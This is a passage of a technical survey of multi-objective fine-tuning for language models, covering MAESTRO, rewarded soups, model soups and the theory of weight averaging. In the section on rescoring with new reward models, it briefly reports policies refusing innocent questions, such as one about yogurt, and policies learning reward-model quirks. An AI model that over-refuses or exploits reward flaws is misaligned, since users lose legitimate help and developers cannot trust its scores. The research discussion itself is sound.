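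Each round starts with the adversary. It draws eight prompts with a set of weights for each, and the current policy answers them. For each attribute, the method compares a response's reward with the others in the batch and converts it to a score between 0 and 1, roughly its rank. This keeps a reward with large numbers from dominating, and nobody has to know the reward's range beforehand. The weighted sum of these scores is R. With b as the batch average of R, ψ as the digamma function (the derivative of ln Γ) and S = α₁ + … + αₙ, the update is

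gᵢ = average of (R − b) × (ln wᵢ − ψ(αᵢ) + ψ(S)),

αᵢ ← αᵢ × exp(−ηgᵢ).

Suppose α is (1, 1), so the second bracket equals ln wᵢ + 1, and the batch has two samples. The policy's R is 0.3 at weights (0.9, 0.1) and 0.7 at (0.1, 0.9). Then g₁ ≈ −0.22 and g₂ ≈ 0.22. With η = 0.1, α moves to about (1.02, 0.98), so the next sampled weights will favour the first attribute slightly more often. If the policy does worst at even splits, both parameters rise and the sampled weights concentrate around (0.5, 0.5).

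To update the policy, the program then draws 64 prompts with weights from the new distribution and collects responses. A separate value function for each attribute predicts its reward, which yields one advantage per attribute. The method sums these advantages using the weights stated in the prompt, then makes a standard PPO update.

The adversary may direct training toward weightings that the policy already serves well, because it measures the reward and not the shortfall from the best achievable reward. When attributes conflict, even the best possible policy earns less at equal weights than when one attribute has all the weight. With the policies A (1, 9) and C (9, 1) from the previous section, the highest total is 5 at equal weights and 9 at either extreme. Lee and colleagues also describe the rank-based update as a heuristic, not an exact gradient of the minimax objective. The better evidence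 for the update is the comparison with the three fixed distributions, which MAESTRO matched or beat on both attribute pairs.

### How its trade-offs compare

Lee and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on two collections of assistant conversations, HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, and on Reddit TL;DR, a set of posts to summarise. The assistant tasks used two or three of the attributes harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. The summarisation task balanced summary quality against faithfulness to the post. The table gives averages over five runs, and its results for pairs of assistant attributes come from BeaverTails. The lowest weighted reward is a method's lowest score across the tested weightings. Bone Soups merges experts trained on mixed rewards, and Panacea feeds the preference weights into an adapter.

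| Attribute pair | Method | Hypervolume | Lowest weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness and helpfulness | Rewarded soups | 8.79 | 0.29 |
| | Bone Soups | 9.48 | 0.41 |
| | Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 0.02 |
| | Panacea | 7.72 | 0.32 |
| | MAESTRO | 10.59 | 0.76 |
| Humour and helpfulness | Rewarded soups | 5.54 | 0.35 |
| | Bone Soups | 6.98 | 0.67 |
| | Rewards-in-Context | 4.55 | −0.05 |
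| | Panacea | 4.46 | 0.20 |
| | MAESTRO | 8.87 | 1.08 |
| Summary quality and faithfulness | Rewarded soups | 0.92 | −0.27 |
| | Bone Soups | 1.47 | −0.18 |
| | Rewards-in-Context | 1.32 | −0.24 |
| | Panacea | 0.79 | −0.62 |
| | MAESTRO | 1.48 | −0.28 |

MAESTRO leads clearly on both assistant pairs, and its gain at the worst-served weighting is what the adversary is expected to produce. Its lead in hypervolume on summaries is smaller than the variation between runs. The two reward models for summaries ranked pairs of responses the same way 44 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance, so there was little conflict for any method to manage. For harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails, agreement was only 26 per cent.

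MAESTRO's fronts on the assistant tasks also matched or exceeded those of scalarised training with a separate policy for each of eleven weightings. A shared policy cannot beat the optimum at any weighting, so where it did better, the separate policies must not have reached their optima. MO-ODPO is missing from the table because its front stayed collapsed in this setting, even after extra passes through the data. Lee and colleagues trained only a LoRA adapter on Llama-2-7B, whereas Gupta and colleagues had trained all the parameters of a PaLM 2 model. Lee and colleagues suspect that MO-ODPO needs a starting model whose responses already vary along both attributes.

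Every method in the table except Rewards-in-Context was trained by reinforcement learning against the same reward models that scored it, so these methods may have learned those models' quirks. Lee and colleagues therefore rescored the harmlessness and helpfulness responses with reward models not used in training. MAESTRO kept the outermost front, but Rewards-in-Context collapsed on both datasets, probably because it learns to reproduce particular scores from particular reward models.

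The check also exposed a fault in the original harmlessness reward model. On HH-RLHF, policies with a high weight on harmlessness refused innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The original reward model rewarded these refusals, while the new one penalised them. A conditioned policy can follow the stated weights and still behave badly if a reward model scores its attribute incorrectly.

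### Long prompts, small changes and new attributes

A short prefix can have less influence when the rest of the prompt is long. Lee and colleagues note that MAESTRO's margin was widest on BeaverTails, whose prompts are longer than those of HH-RLHF, and they credit training the prefix directly against the reward. The datasets also differ in other ways, and the maximum length was 512 tokens, so the result provides little evidence about a prefix in front of a long document. The wording around the weights also matters, since the policy covered less of the range at the extremes without the text explaining the attributes.

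Prompt conditioning can also respond weakly to changes in the weights. Karouzos and Aletras trained CLP's prompt variant on Qwen3.5-9B, a much newer model, and moved the weights from one extreme to the other in eleven settings. Average helpfulness varied by only 0.300 points and harmlessness by 0.379, compared with 1.931 and 1.982 for their jointly trained adapters. When an attribute's weight increased, its average score fell in three of ten steps for helpfulness and two of ten for harmlessness. The comparison did not include MAESTRO, so it did not test whether MAESTRO's adversary would help.

 

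Sharing one policy may weaken its response to the preference weights. A policy that ignored the prefix would be trained on each of two rewards at half weight on average, while a specialist is trained on its own reward at full weight. The same KL penalty is therefore twice as strong relative to each reward for the shared policy. Lowering the penalty in proportion improved MAESTRO's fronts, which suggests the policy had not fully learned to use the prefix. Those runs also allowed more total drift from the starting model, so the lower penalty may not explain the whole gain.

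A new attribute is harder to accommodate. Its reward was not in the training objective, so the developer usually has to supply a reward model and train again. MAESTRO's transfer test shows a partial exception. Lee and colleagues took a policy trained on harmlessness and helpfulness, changed only the prefix, and measured it on humour and helpfulness. They also ran the test in the opposite direction. The transferred policy traced most of a front, over a range four to five times as wide as the starting model's with the same prompts. Training had evidently taught the policy something general about acting on stated percentages.

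The test was fairly easy, however. Both pairs included helpfulness, so only one attribute was new, and the prefix described it in words. The humour reward also favours brief, casual replies over long explanations, so a policy that has learned to move between detailed answers and short refusals may already have part of the skill it needs. An attribute that is hard to describe, or that has little in common with the trained ones, could transfer much less well. The test also did not add a third attribute to a policy trained on two, since MAESTRO's three-attribute policy had all three rewards from the start.

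## Rewarded soups: one policy per reward, averaged afterwards

A conditioned policy needs only one training run, but that run has to include every reward, and adding an attribute usually means training again. With rewarded soups, the developer instead trains a separate policy on each reward and then averages the policies' parameters. No training run optimises a compromise between attributes, so the method works only if averaging produces good policies.

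### Model soups

The name and the averaging method come from image recognition. Developers who fine-tune a model usually try many training settings, such as different learning rates, and keep only the version that does best on held-out data. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) instead averaged the parameters of several versions. They fine-tuned the image model CLIP 72 times for ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying photographs. The best single version classified 80.38 per cent of the test images correctly. A uniform soup, the plain average of all 72, scored 79.97 per cent. To make a greedy soup, they went through the versions from highest to lowest validation accuracy and kept each one only if including it did not lower the averaged model's accuracy. This soup used five versions and reached 81.03 per cent. With a larger model, ViT-G, the greedy soup used 14 of 58 versions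 and reached 90.94 per cent, a record at the time.

Averaging can fail when the versions' weights have moved too far apart. Wortsman and colleagues saw this mainly with high learning rates, and the greedy recipe leaves out most of those versions because they are also less accurate. The gains from averaging were smaller for text classification than for images.

All the models in a model soup are trained for the same goal, and averaging them is meant to produce one better model. Rame and colleagues kept the training settings fixed and varied the reward, so that averaging could be used to choose a balance between rewards. They also tested an ordinary model soup by averaging two captioning models trained on the same reward with different random seeds. This mostly reduced the variation between runs and covered only a small part of the Pareto front.

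### The algorithm

Rewarded soups has three steps:

1. **Training.** Make a copy of one pre-trained model for each of the N rewards, and train each copy on its own reward. This gives N experts with parameters θ₁, …, θ_N. The runs do not depend on each other, so they can take place on different machines.
2. **Selection.** Choose mixing coefficients λ₁, …, λ_N, which are non-negative and sum to one, and compute θ_λ = λ₁θ₁ + … + λ_Nθ_N. To find good coefficients, try many sets, let each averaged model respond to validation prompts, and keep the set that scores highest on the user's reward.
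3. **Generation.** Use the averaged model like any other. It has the size and speed of a single expert.

Rewarded soups averages each parameter separately. If a parameter is 0.30 in the helpfulness expert and 0.10 in the harmlessness expert, a 60/40 mixture sets it to 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.22.

Selecting a mixture requires no training, but the developer still has to generate and score responses for each candidate. If the weights vary in steps of 0.1, there are 11 mixtures of two experts, 66 of three and 1,001 of five. Scalarised training would need a full run for each mixture.

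Both methods compute a weighted average, but at different moments. With R_i(θ) as the average reward i of a model with parameters θ, they produce

scalarised training: the θ that maximises w₁R₁(θ) + … + w_NR_N(θ),

rewarded soups: λ₁ × (the θ that maximises R₁) + … + λ_N × (the θ that maximises R_N).

In scalarised training, every response is scored on all the attributes, and the policy learns which responses have a high combined score. In rewarded soups, each expert is trained on only one reward, so no run rewards a response for being both helpful and harmless. But changing the balance only requires a new average, and adding an attribute only requires one more run from the same starting model, without retraining the existing experts.

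### Two working hypotheses

Neural networks are not linear, so a model halfway between two good models could be a bad one. Rame and colleagues therefore state two working hypotheses and test them by experiment. The first, an extension of linear mode connectivity to several rewards, is that for all coefficients λ and every reward k,

R_k(λ₁θ₁ + … + λ_Nθ_N) ≥ λ₁R_k(θ₁) + … + λ_NR_k(θ_N).

Suppose the helpfulness expert scores 8 for helpfulness and 2 for harmlessness, and the harmlessness expert scores 2 and 8. Under the hypothesis, the model halfway between them must score at least 5 on both. Scores of 6 and 6 would meet this requirement, but 4 for helpfulness and 9 for harmlessness would not, despite the higher total, because helpfulness is below 5.

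The first hypothesis is only that averaging parameters does no worse than picking an expert at random. A system that chose between the two experts by coin toss for each prompt would also average 5 and 5.

The second, much stronger hypothesis is that the averaged models, taken over all possible λ, form a Pareto coverage set, meaning that each trade-off on the Pareto front is achieved by at least one of them. If scalarised training reached scores of 7 and 7 in the example and no averaged model did, this hypothesis would be false even though the first held.

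Since the true front is unknown, Rame and colleagues compare the averages with scalarised policies trained with the same data, algorithm and settings. If the two perform equally well, averaging loses little relative to scalarised training, though both may be far from the best possible. Rame and colleagues also prove that the two hypotheses hold approximately in the simplified case where the rewards are quadratic functions of the parameters.

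### Users who want a weighted sum

The second hypothesis has a useful consequence. Suppose a user's own reward is a weighted sum of the training rewards,

R̂ = μ₁R₁ + … + μ_NR_N,

with preference weights μ that nobody knew during training. Rame and colleagues prove that if the second hypothesis holds, some choice of λ gives an averaged model that is optimal for this user.

The proof is short when all the weights are positive. Let θ* be the best possible policy for the user. It is on the Pareto front, because any policy that dominated it would have a higher weighted sum. By the second hypothesis, some averaged model has the same score as θ* on every reward, and therefore the same weighted sum. The argument would also work for a user whose satisfaction is not a weighted sum, as long as that satisfaction rises with each training reward. It does not cover a user who cares about something that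 no training reward measures.

The lemma shows that a good λ exists, but not how to find it. In an image-captioning experiment, Rame and colleagues found that setting λ = μ came close to the best result, as did choosing λ on validation data. In *Evolutionary Soups*, Kong, Staab and colleagues (2026) found that setting λ = μ worked less well, leaving up to 24.7 per cent of the attainable utility unused on a summarisation task.

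### Summaries and answers from LLaMA

For the text experiments, Rame and colleagues started from a LLaMA-7B model that they had fine-tuned to follow instructions, then trained a LoRA adapter with PPO for each reward. In the two summarisation tasks, one reward model scored how complete a summary was and the other scored how faithful it was to the source. The outputs were only 16 to 32 tokens long.

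Summaries of a news article about vigilantes in Malawi show the effect of λ. The completeness expert wrote that mobs had been killing people suspected of being vampires, and that the UN and the US embassy had declared no-go zones. The faithfulness expert wrote only: "Malawi vigilante violence has caused widespread panic and death." A summary with fewer details has fewer chances to contradict the article. As λ moved towards the faithfulness expert, the summaries mostly became shorter and vaguer but remained grammatical. On news summaries in general, perplexity (how unexpected a text is to another language model) also changed gradually between the two experts' values.

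On both tasks, the averaged models scored above the straight line between the experts, as the first hypothesis requires. The evidence for the second hypothesis was mixed. On news articles, the averaged models' hypervolume (given in the first section) was 8 per cent lower than that of scalarised training, and on Reddit posts it was less than 1 per cent higher.

The evidence from the other text tasks is thinner. For answers to technical questions, film reviews and a helpful assistant, each comparison included only one scalarised policy, trained on equally weighted rewards, and the averaged policies roughly matched it. The researchers also trained four assistant policies, each on a different reward model, and averaged them equally to show that the method extends beyond two rewards. However, all four reward models scored whether an answer was adequate, and differed mainly in their architecture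 and training. Averaging policies trained for much the same attribute is probably easier than balancing helpfulness against harmlessness.

### Captions, images and a running humanoid

The experiments outside text generation covered a wider range of conflicts. The table compares the averaged models with scalarised training in the main cases. The figures in brackets are areas above the front, so lower is better.

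| Task | Rewards | Result of averaging against scalarised training |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Completeness, faithfulness | Slightly worse (0.367 against 0.340) |
| Reddit summaries | Completeness, faithfulness | Slightly better (1.176 against 1.186) |
| Image captions | BLEU1, ROUGE | Equal (0.140 for both) |
| Image captions | BLEU4, ROUGE | Better |
| Image captions | BLEU1, METEOR | Worse |
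| Image generation | Two aesthetic scores | Better |
| Image generation | Two aesthetic scores, safety | Worse |
| Humanoid running | Speed, speed with a penalty for effort | Slightly worse at the midpoint |

The captioning rewards are formulas that compare a caption with captions written by people. BLEU1 measures how many of the caption's words also appear in the human captions, and BLEU4 does the same for sequences of four words. ROUGE measures how much of the human captions the caption covers, METEOR also counts synonyms as matches, and CIDEr gives more weight to distinctive words. The starting model had already been trained on CIDEr, so it served as the CIDEr expert, and Rame and colleagues trained the other four. An equal average of the five beat the starting model on every metric except CIDEr.

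Intermediate mixtures of the BLEU1 and ROUGE experts also scored better than either expert on metrics that were not used in training. This suggests that averaging can help somewhat even when the user's reward is not a weighted sum of the training rewards.

For image generation, Rame and colleagues used a diffusion model with 2.2 billion parameters and two models that score images for aesthetic quality. *Ava* was trained on 250,000 rated images, and *cafe* on 3,500 photographs and anime pictures. For each scoring model, they generated 10,000 images, discarded the lower-scoring half, and fine-tuned a tenth of the diffusion model's parameters on the rest, giving higher-scoring images more influence. A weighted average of the two fine-tuned models with 10 or 20 per cent of the *cafe* one beat the pure *ava* one on both scores, including *ava*'s own. The researchers suspect that averaging also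 smooths out some of the noise in individual training runs, as it does in model soups, and that this explains the cases where it beat scalarised training.

Adding a third reward, for images that a detector classified as safe, changed the result. The detector flagged low-quality images less often, so this reward conflicted with the other two, and scalarised training did better than averaging. The captioning results follow the same pattern. Averaging did better than scalarised training with BLEU4 and ROUGE, which reward similar captions. It did worse when METEOR was one of the rewards, and training on METEOR made the other metrics worse. The method therefore seems weakest where the attributes conflict most, which is also where users most need an adjustable balance.

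In the locomotion test, a simulated humanoid had to run. Its reward was

velocity − α × (sum of squared actions),

where the second term penalises forceful movements. After pre-training with α = 0.1, the researchers trained a risky policy with α = 0 and a cautious one with α = 1. The averages beat the straight line between the two, but a policy trained directly with α = 0.5 was slightly better than they were.

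Another captioning test shows more directly that the second hypothesis is not strictly true. Rame and colleagues trained a third model on an equal mixture of BLEU1 and ROUGE, and averaged it with each of the two experts. This gave a better front than averaging only the two experts, which had left out some of the available trade-offs. A developer who has the compute for a few extra runs could use scalarised policies as intermediate points between distant experts.

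Small losses of this kind may be acceptable because averaging requires training fewer policies. Rame and colleagues found that when users' preference weights are spread evenly between two rewards, a developer needs many more than two scalarised policies to serve the average user as well as two experts and their mixtures do.

### Averaging predictions instead

Another way to combine two experts is to run both and average their predictions. In the captioning experiment with BLEU1 and ROUGE, this gave better results than averaging the parameters, but generation took twice as much compute. Rame and colleagues regard averaging the parameters as a less compute-intensive approximation to averaging the predictions, accurate as long as the experts stay close together.

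The earlier work on model soups found a similar gap on ImageNet, where the best combination of CLIP predictions was 81.90 per cent accurate and the greedy soup 81.03 per cent. But on five test sets with unusual kinds of images, the soup was more accurate, at 50.75 per cent against 49.44. Averaging predictions is therefore not always better than averaging weights, even for a developer who can run all the models.

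### Limits that the researchers state

Rame and colleagues acknowledge that they rely heavily on observation, because no full theory explains why models fine-tuned from the same starting point can be averaged, and their own proofs cover only simplified rewards. The models must share a pre-trained starting point, since averaging fails for networks trained from scratch. Long training could also move the models' weights too far apart to average well, although the averages still did well when the researchers doubled the number of passes through the data for news summaries and captions.

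The guarantee for users assumes a linear reward, which "Rewarded soups" says cannot capture every human preference. A user might, for example, refuse any answer below a certain level of safety, however helpful it is. The method also inherits the faults of its reward models. If an expert has learned to exploit a flaw in its reward, the averaged model will do so too, perhaps in a weaker form.

User control also raises a concern, because models tailored to each person could reinforce biases and contribute to polarisation. The researchers support "personalization within bounds", and suggest that the expert models could set these bounds. A user who can only mix carefully inspected experts has less freedom than one who can train a model on any reward. But one of those experts may have learned to be helpful without regard to harm, and a user can still give it all the weight.

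### Rewarded soups as a baseline

By 2026, rewarded soups had become a standard baseline, and most newer methods beat it. In the comparison by Lee and colleagues, it ranked third or fourth of five methods. It has also lost some of its advantage in training compute. MAESTRO, the conditioned policy that ranked first, took 8.95 GPU hours to train, less than half the time needed for the two experts.

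Rewarded soups tend to be weaker at averages between the experts than at the experts themselves, as in the comparison by Gupta and colleagues. This is expected, since the method trains policies only at the extremes.

Karouzos and Aletras tested the same averaging on recent models, using two adapters trained with GDPO. For helpfulness and harmlessness, they compared it with their own jointly trained adapters and with five specialists, each trained with GDPO for one fixed balance. Higher hypervolume is better.

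| Base model | Two experts, averaged | Five specialists | Jointly trained adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.6239 | 0.4628 | 0.7625 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.7373 | 0.7385 | 0.7913 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.7426 | 0.7409 | 0.8735 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.7479 | 0.7518 | 0.8547 |

On the Qwen models, averaging the policies from two training runs gave almost the same hypervolume as training five specialists. The comparison slightly favours averaging, because the averaged policies cover eleven mixtures and the specialists cover only five balances. The original argument for rewarded soups, that averaging approximates a set of scalarised policies with fewer training runs, therefore still holds on these models. But the jointly trained adapters needed only one run and did clearly better on all four models.

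Averaging was less reliable when the model had to rewrite comments to reveal less about the writer while keeping their wording. On Qwen3.6-27B, the averages reached a hypervolume of 0.3598, not far above the untrained model's 0.3414, while the five specialists reached 0.4224.

Kong and colleagues found that rewarded soups was the strongest adjustable baseline overall on a task that balanced helpfulness and safety, though their own method did better. They point out that rewarded soups applies the same coefficients to every prompt, a limitation that better experts would not remove. If a user chooses an equal mixture, the harmlessness expert's half may be worth having for a question about explosives but may only make the answer less useful for a question about pasta. Their method therefore uses a small network to set the coefficients at each layer, depending on the text the model is processing.

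Outside language models, *LEMUR* (2026) reports a clearer failure in a simulated running task. Two control policies started from the same initialisation and learned from similar teachers, one weighting the two objectives 60/40 and the other 40/60. Averaging the policies' parameters still did not produce adequate compromises.

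## Why averaging weights can work, and when it fails

Averaging works when the experts' weights are close together and the loss changes gently between them. Simple approximations show how distance and curvature affect the averaged model's loss, and why even a successful average can miss the best compromise.

### Linear mode connectivity

In 2018, two research groups found curved paths of almost constant loss between image classifiers trained from different random starting points, though the straight lines between those classifiers crossed regions of high loss. A year later, Nagarajan and Kolter found straight paths of constant error between small networks that started from the same parameters but trained on different images of handwritten digits. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) recount these results in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* and investigate how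 much training two networks must share before a straight path exists between them.

They trained an image classifier for k steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with a different random order and different random alterations of the images. They then measured the error E at 30 points on the line between the finished copies. The height of the barrier is

max over λ of E((1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂) − ½[E(θ₁) + E(θ₂)].

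Two networks are linearly mode connected if this barrier is close to zero. Frankle and colleagues allowed up to 2 percentage points for noise.

When the copies separated before any training, all but the smallest network had a severe barrier, and models near the middle of the line did no better than random guessing. The barrier disappeared when the copies shared the early part of training. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, sharing the first 1.5 per cent of training was enough for the VGG-16 network and 3 per cent for ResNet-20. On the much larger ImageNet, Inception-v3 needed 16 per cent and ResNet-50 20 per cent.

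Copies that split later also have less time to drift apart, which could have explained the result. Frankle and colleagues therefore repeated the test on CIFAR-10, giving every copy a full training run after the split. The barriers were the same. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) repeats the branching experiment with a deeper network, ResNet-110, and also finds that later splits lower the loss along the line.

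The experts in rewarded soups separate only after pre-training is complete, so they should be well past this point. But the copies in these experiments learned the same task from the same data, while the first rewarded soups hypothesis concerns experts trained on different rewards, so it needs separate evidence.

### Why a shared start matters

Averaging weights can fail partly because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Suppose a network has two inputs, a and b, and two hidden neurons. The first neuron copies a, the second copies b, and the output is 2 × (first neuron) − 2 × (second neuron), which equals 2a − 2b. A second network computes the same function with the neurons swapped, so its first neuron copies b with an output weight of −2, and its second copies a with an output weight of 2. If we average the two networks' weights, both neurons compute (a + b)/2 and both output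 weights are zero, so the averaged network always outputs zero.

A network with L hidden layers of n neurons has (n!)^L equivalent orderings of its neurons, and networks trained separately from scratch will almost never have matching ones. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, argue that pre-training gives each neuron a role that fine-tuning mostly preserves, so averaging combines parameters that do similar jobs. A shared random initialisation gives neurons no such roles, which may be why averaging failed in *LEMUR* for two control policies that shared one.

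Researchers can also match the neurons after training. *BUMP* (2026) describes earlier work in which Ainsworth and colleagues reordered the neurons of one network to match another's and removed the barrier between the two. For large transformers, reordering alone may not be enough. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) aligns independently trained models using rotations and other invertible transformations before interpolating. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, aligns collections of networks to a common arrangement instead of matching each one to a chosen reference. Developers who fine-tune their experts from the same language model can usually skip this step.

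### Averaging parameters and averaging predictions

A short calculation shows why averaging the parameters of nearby experts approximates averaging their predictions. Let f(x, θ) be one output of the model for input x, such as the probability of a particular next token, and let θ_λ = (1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂. Then

θ₁ − θ_λ = λ(θ₁ − θ₂),

θ₂ − θ_λ = −(1 − λ)(θ₁ − θ₂).

For a small change in the parameters, the output changes by roughly the gradient times the change. With g as the gradient of f at θ_λ, this gives

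f(x, θ₁) ≈ f(x, θ_λ) + λ g · (θ₁ − θ₂),

f(x, θ₂) ≈ f(x, θ_λ) − (1 − λ) g · (θ₁ − θ₂).

Multiplying the first line by 1 − λ and the second by λ makes the two gradient terms equal and opposite. They cancel when the lines are added:

(1 − λ) f(x, θ₁) + λ f(x, θ₂) ≈ f(x, θ_λ).

The left side is the average of the predictions, and the right side is the prediction of the averaged model. The difference between them grows with the square of the distance between the experts. Suppose a model has one parameter and the output f = θ². For experts at 1.0 and 1.2, averaging the predictions gives 1.22 and averaging the parameters gives 1.21, a difference of 0.01. Experts at 1 and 3 are ten times as far apart, and the results are 5 and 4, a difference a hundred times as large.

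Rame and colleagues extend this argument to rewards. If the reward changes smoothly with the output, the averaged model gets about the same reward as the averaged predictions. The argument does not show that averaged predictions are a good compromise between two attributes.

### Curvature and distance

The next term in the expansion shows what merging does to the loss. Let L be the loss on one attribute, d = θ₁ − θ₂ the difference between the experts, and H the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes its curvature. If H hardly changes between the experts, the constant and linear terms cancel as before, and

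L(θ_λ) − [(1 − λ)L(θ₁) + λL(θ₂)] ≈ −½ λ(1 − λ) dᵀHd.

The product dᵀHd is the curvature of the loss along the line between the experts, multiplied by the squared distance between them. If the loss is bowl-shaped along that line, dᵀHd is positive and the merged model has a lower loss than the weighted average of the experts' losses. If there is a ridge between the experts, dᵀHd is negative and the merged model has a higher loss than that average.

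Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VC-Soup*, a method that trains experts on preference pairs where the attributes agree, derive an upper limit from this formula. If the curvature is never larger than K in either direction, then

extra loss ≤ ½ λ(1 − λ) K‖d‖².

At the midpoint the limit is K‖d‖²/8, which Song and Zheng also give. Halving the distance between the experts divides the limit by four. For a fixed K, the limit depends only on this distance, but the extra loss itself does not, contrary to what Xu and colleagues conclude. Two distant experts on opposite sides of a wide bowl in the loss surface can merge well.

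A user may care more about how the merged model compares with the better expert. If θ₁ minimises the loss on helpfulness, L₁, the gradient there is zero, and

L₁(θ_λ) − L₁(θ₁) ≈ ½ λ² dᵀH₁d.

Here positive curvature raises the merged model's loss above the helpfulness expert's. At the midpoint, the difference is dᵀH₁d/8, and the merged model's loss is lower than the average of the two experts' losses by the same amount. Averaging can therefore give a lower loss on average than picking one of the two experts at random, and still lose much of what each expert learned.

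### When the average is the best compromise

For some rewards, averaging loses nothing. In the simplest case that Rame and colleagues analyse, each reward falls away from its expert equally in all directions:

R_i(θ) = R_i(θ_i) − η_i‖θ − θ_i‖²,

where η_i sets how steeply it falls. For preference weights μ_i, setting the derivative of the weighted sum to zero gives the best parameters:

θ* = (μ₁η₁θ₁ + … + μ_Nη_Nθ_N) / (μ₁η₁ + … + μ_Nη_N).

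This is always a weighted average of the experts. If all the η_i are equal, the best mixing coefficients are the preference weights. Otherwise they shift towards the more sharply curved reward. Suppose the preference weights are 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, but the harmlessness reward is three times as sharply curved. The best coefficient for the helpfulness expert is then 0.7/(0.7 + 0.9) ≈ 0.44. This is one reason to choose coefficients on validation prompts instead of copying the preference weights.

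The result breaks down when the rewards have different curvature in different directions. Take a model with two parameters, x and y, and the rewards

R₁ = −½[x² + 4y²],

R₂ = −½[4(x − 1)² + (y − 1)²].

The first expert is at (0, 0) and the second at (1, 1). R₁ is four times as sensitive to y as to x, and R₂ is four times as sensitive to x as to y.

| Policy | R₁ | R₂ |
|---|---|---|
| First expert, (0, 0) | 0 | −2.5 |
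| Second expert, (1, 1) | −2.5 | 0 |
| Coin toss between the experts | −1.25 | −1.25 |
| Averaged parameters, (0.5, 0.5) | −0.625 | −0.625 |
| Best policy for equal weights, (0.8, 0.2) | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The average and every other mixture beat the coin toss on both rewards, as the first rewarded soups hypothesis requires. But (0.8, 0.2) is better than the average on both rewards, so the average is not on the Pareto front. The first hypothesis can therefore hold even when the second, that averaging reaches the whole front, fails.

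Changing the mixing coefficient does not help. A mixture with coefficient λ for the second expert is at (λ, λ) and scores −2.5λ² on R₁ and −2.5(1 − λ)² on R₂. Reaching −0.4 on R₁ requires λ to be at most 0.4, but reaching it on R₂ requires λ to be at least 0.6. In this example, the experts are the only points on the line that are also on the front. Scalarised training would find (0.8, 0.2) because it can set x mostly to suit the reward that is more sensitive to x, and y mostly to suit the other.

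Rame and colleagues prove a limit on this loss for two quadratic rewards whose curvature matrices are diagonal, as they are here. Let M be the largest ratio between the two rewards' curvatures in any direction, and let Δ be how much each expert beats the other on its own reward, assumed equal for both. For a user who gives the second reward a weight of μ, the best mixture falls short of the best possible policy by at most

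μ²(1 − μ)²(M − 1)² / [μ(1 − μ)(M − 1)² + M] × Δ.

In the example, M = 4, Δ = 2.5 and μ = 0.5, which gives a limit of 0.225. This equals the gap between −0.4 and −0.625, so the example is a worst case for its curvature ratio. With the same Δ and μ, the limit is zero for M = 1, about 0.07 for M = 2 and about 0.42 for M = 10. As M grows without bound, the limit approaches 0.625, and some policy could then satisfy both rewards almost perfectly while the average stayed at −0.625.

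The formula may also explain why averaging does worse on conflicting attributes. Rame and colleagues expect more diverse rewards to have more different curvatures, which increases M, and opposed rewards to push the experts further apart. Both are conjectures about large models, since they did not measure M in their experiments. The proof also assumes that each expert reaches the maximum of its reward, whereas developers normally stop earlier and penalise drift from the starting model.

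The loss comes from using one coefficient for every parameter. With a coefficient of 0.8 for x and 0.2 for y, the mixture would reach the best policy. Methods that estimate curvature can set a coefficient for each parameter, but the estimates are hard to compute for models with billions of parameters. Choosing coefficients for groups of parameters takes less computation. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a company's self-hosted model made by merging three experts, with separate coefficients for different groups of parameters within each layer.

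### Training experts for longer

Longer training normally moves experts further apart, so it should make averaging harder. Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) tested this in *Are we Merging the Right Models?* with Qwen 3.5 models of 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters. They trained LoRA adapters for mathematics, code, instruction following, multilingual questions and safety with supervised fine-tuning. For each expert, they found the training step with the lowest validation loss and saved checkpoints from a quarter of that number of steps to five times that number.

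The average barrier between pairs of experts rose steadily with training but stayed below 0.35 even at five times the reference duration. Kozodoi and colleagues suggest that the low rank of the adapters keeps the experts in the same basin, a connected region of low loss, but they did not train full models for comparison.

A barrier of 0.35 is not negligible. If the loss is the usual average negative log probability per token, an increase of that size lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 30 per cent. But part of the measured barrier may reflect a difference in loss between the experts. The measure subtracts the average loss of the two endpoints, which makes sense when those losses are nearly equal. If they are 1.0 and 1.6, the barrier is at least 0.3 even if the loss changes linearly between them.

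The merged models deteriorated much more than one would expect from the barriers. For most tasks, an equal average of all five experts worked best when they were fine-tuned for at most three quarters of the reference duration. At five times the reference duration, it had lost 14 to 23 percentage points of average accuracy. With the 4-billion-parameter model, accuracy in mathematics fell from 64.8 per cent at a quarter of the reference duration to 45.6 per cent at the reference and 20.3 per cent at five times it. The base model scored 61.6 per cent before fine-tuning. The merged model's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 25.5 per cent at the reference to 6 per cent at the longest duration.

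A low barrier between pairs therefore doesn't guarantee that averaging several experts will work. The merging method also matters. TIES discards small parameter changes and resolves sign conflicts among the rest before combining them. It did best with experts trained well past the reference duration. Kozodoi and colleagues attribute this to long training adding noise, in the form of small changes specific to each expert, which TIES removes and simple averaging keeps. An earlier study by Horoi and colleagues, on smaller models, found that long training harmed TIES too. The newer study used one model family and a constant learning rate, which may have exaggerated overfitting. Averaging LoRA adapters' two matrices separately also creates unwanted cross terms, an error that doesn't arise when averaging full models.

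### Policies trained by reinforcement learning

There is little evidence on policies trained by long reinforcement learning. Rame and colleagues doubled the length of training, but only from two to four passes through the data for news summaries and from six to twelve for captions. The KL penalty used in such training limits changes in the policy's responses and only indirectly limits the distance between parameters.

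Reinforcement learning seems to change the parameters less than supervised training. In *Enough is as good as a feast*, Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained experts from Llama-3.1-8B by both methods. The length of the parameter change was 6.50 for the supervised mathematics expert and 0.78 for the one trained with GRPO. The supervised runs used a learning rate five times as high, which may explain part of the difference. Supervised training on the model's own successful answers gave 2.36, so learning from its own outputs probably also makes the change smaller.

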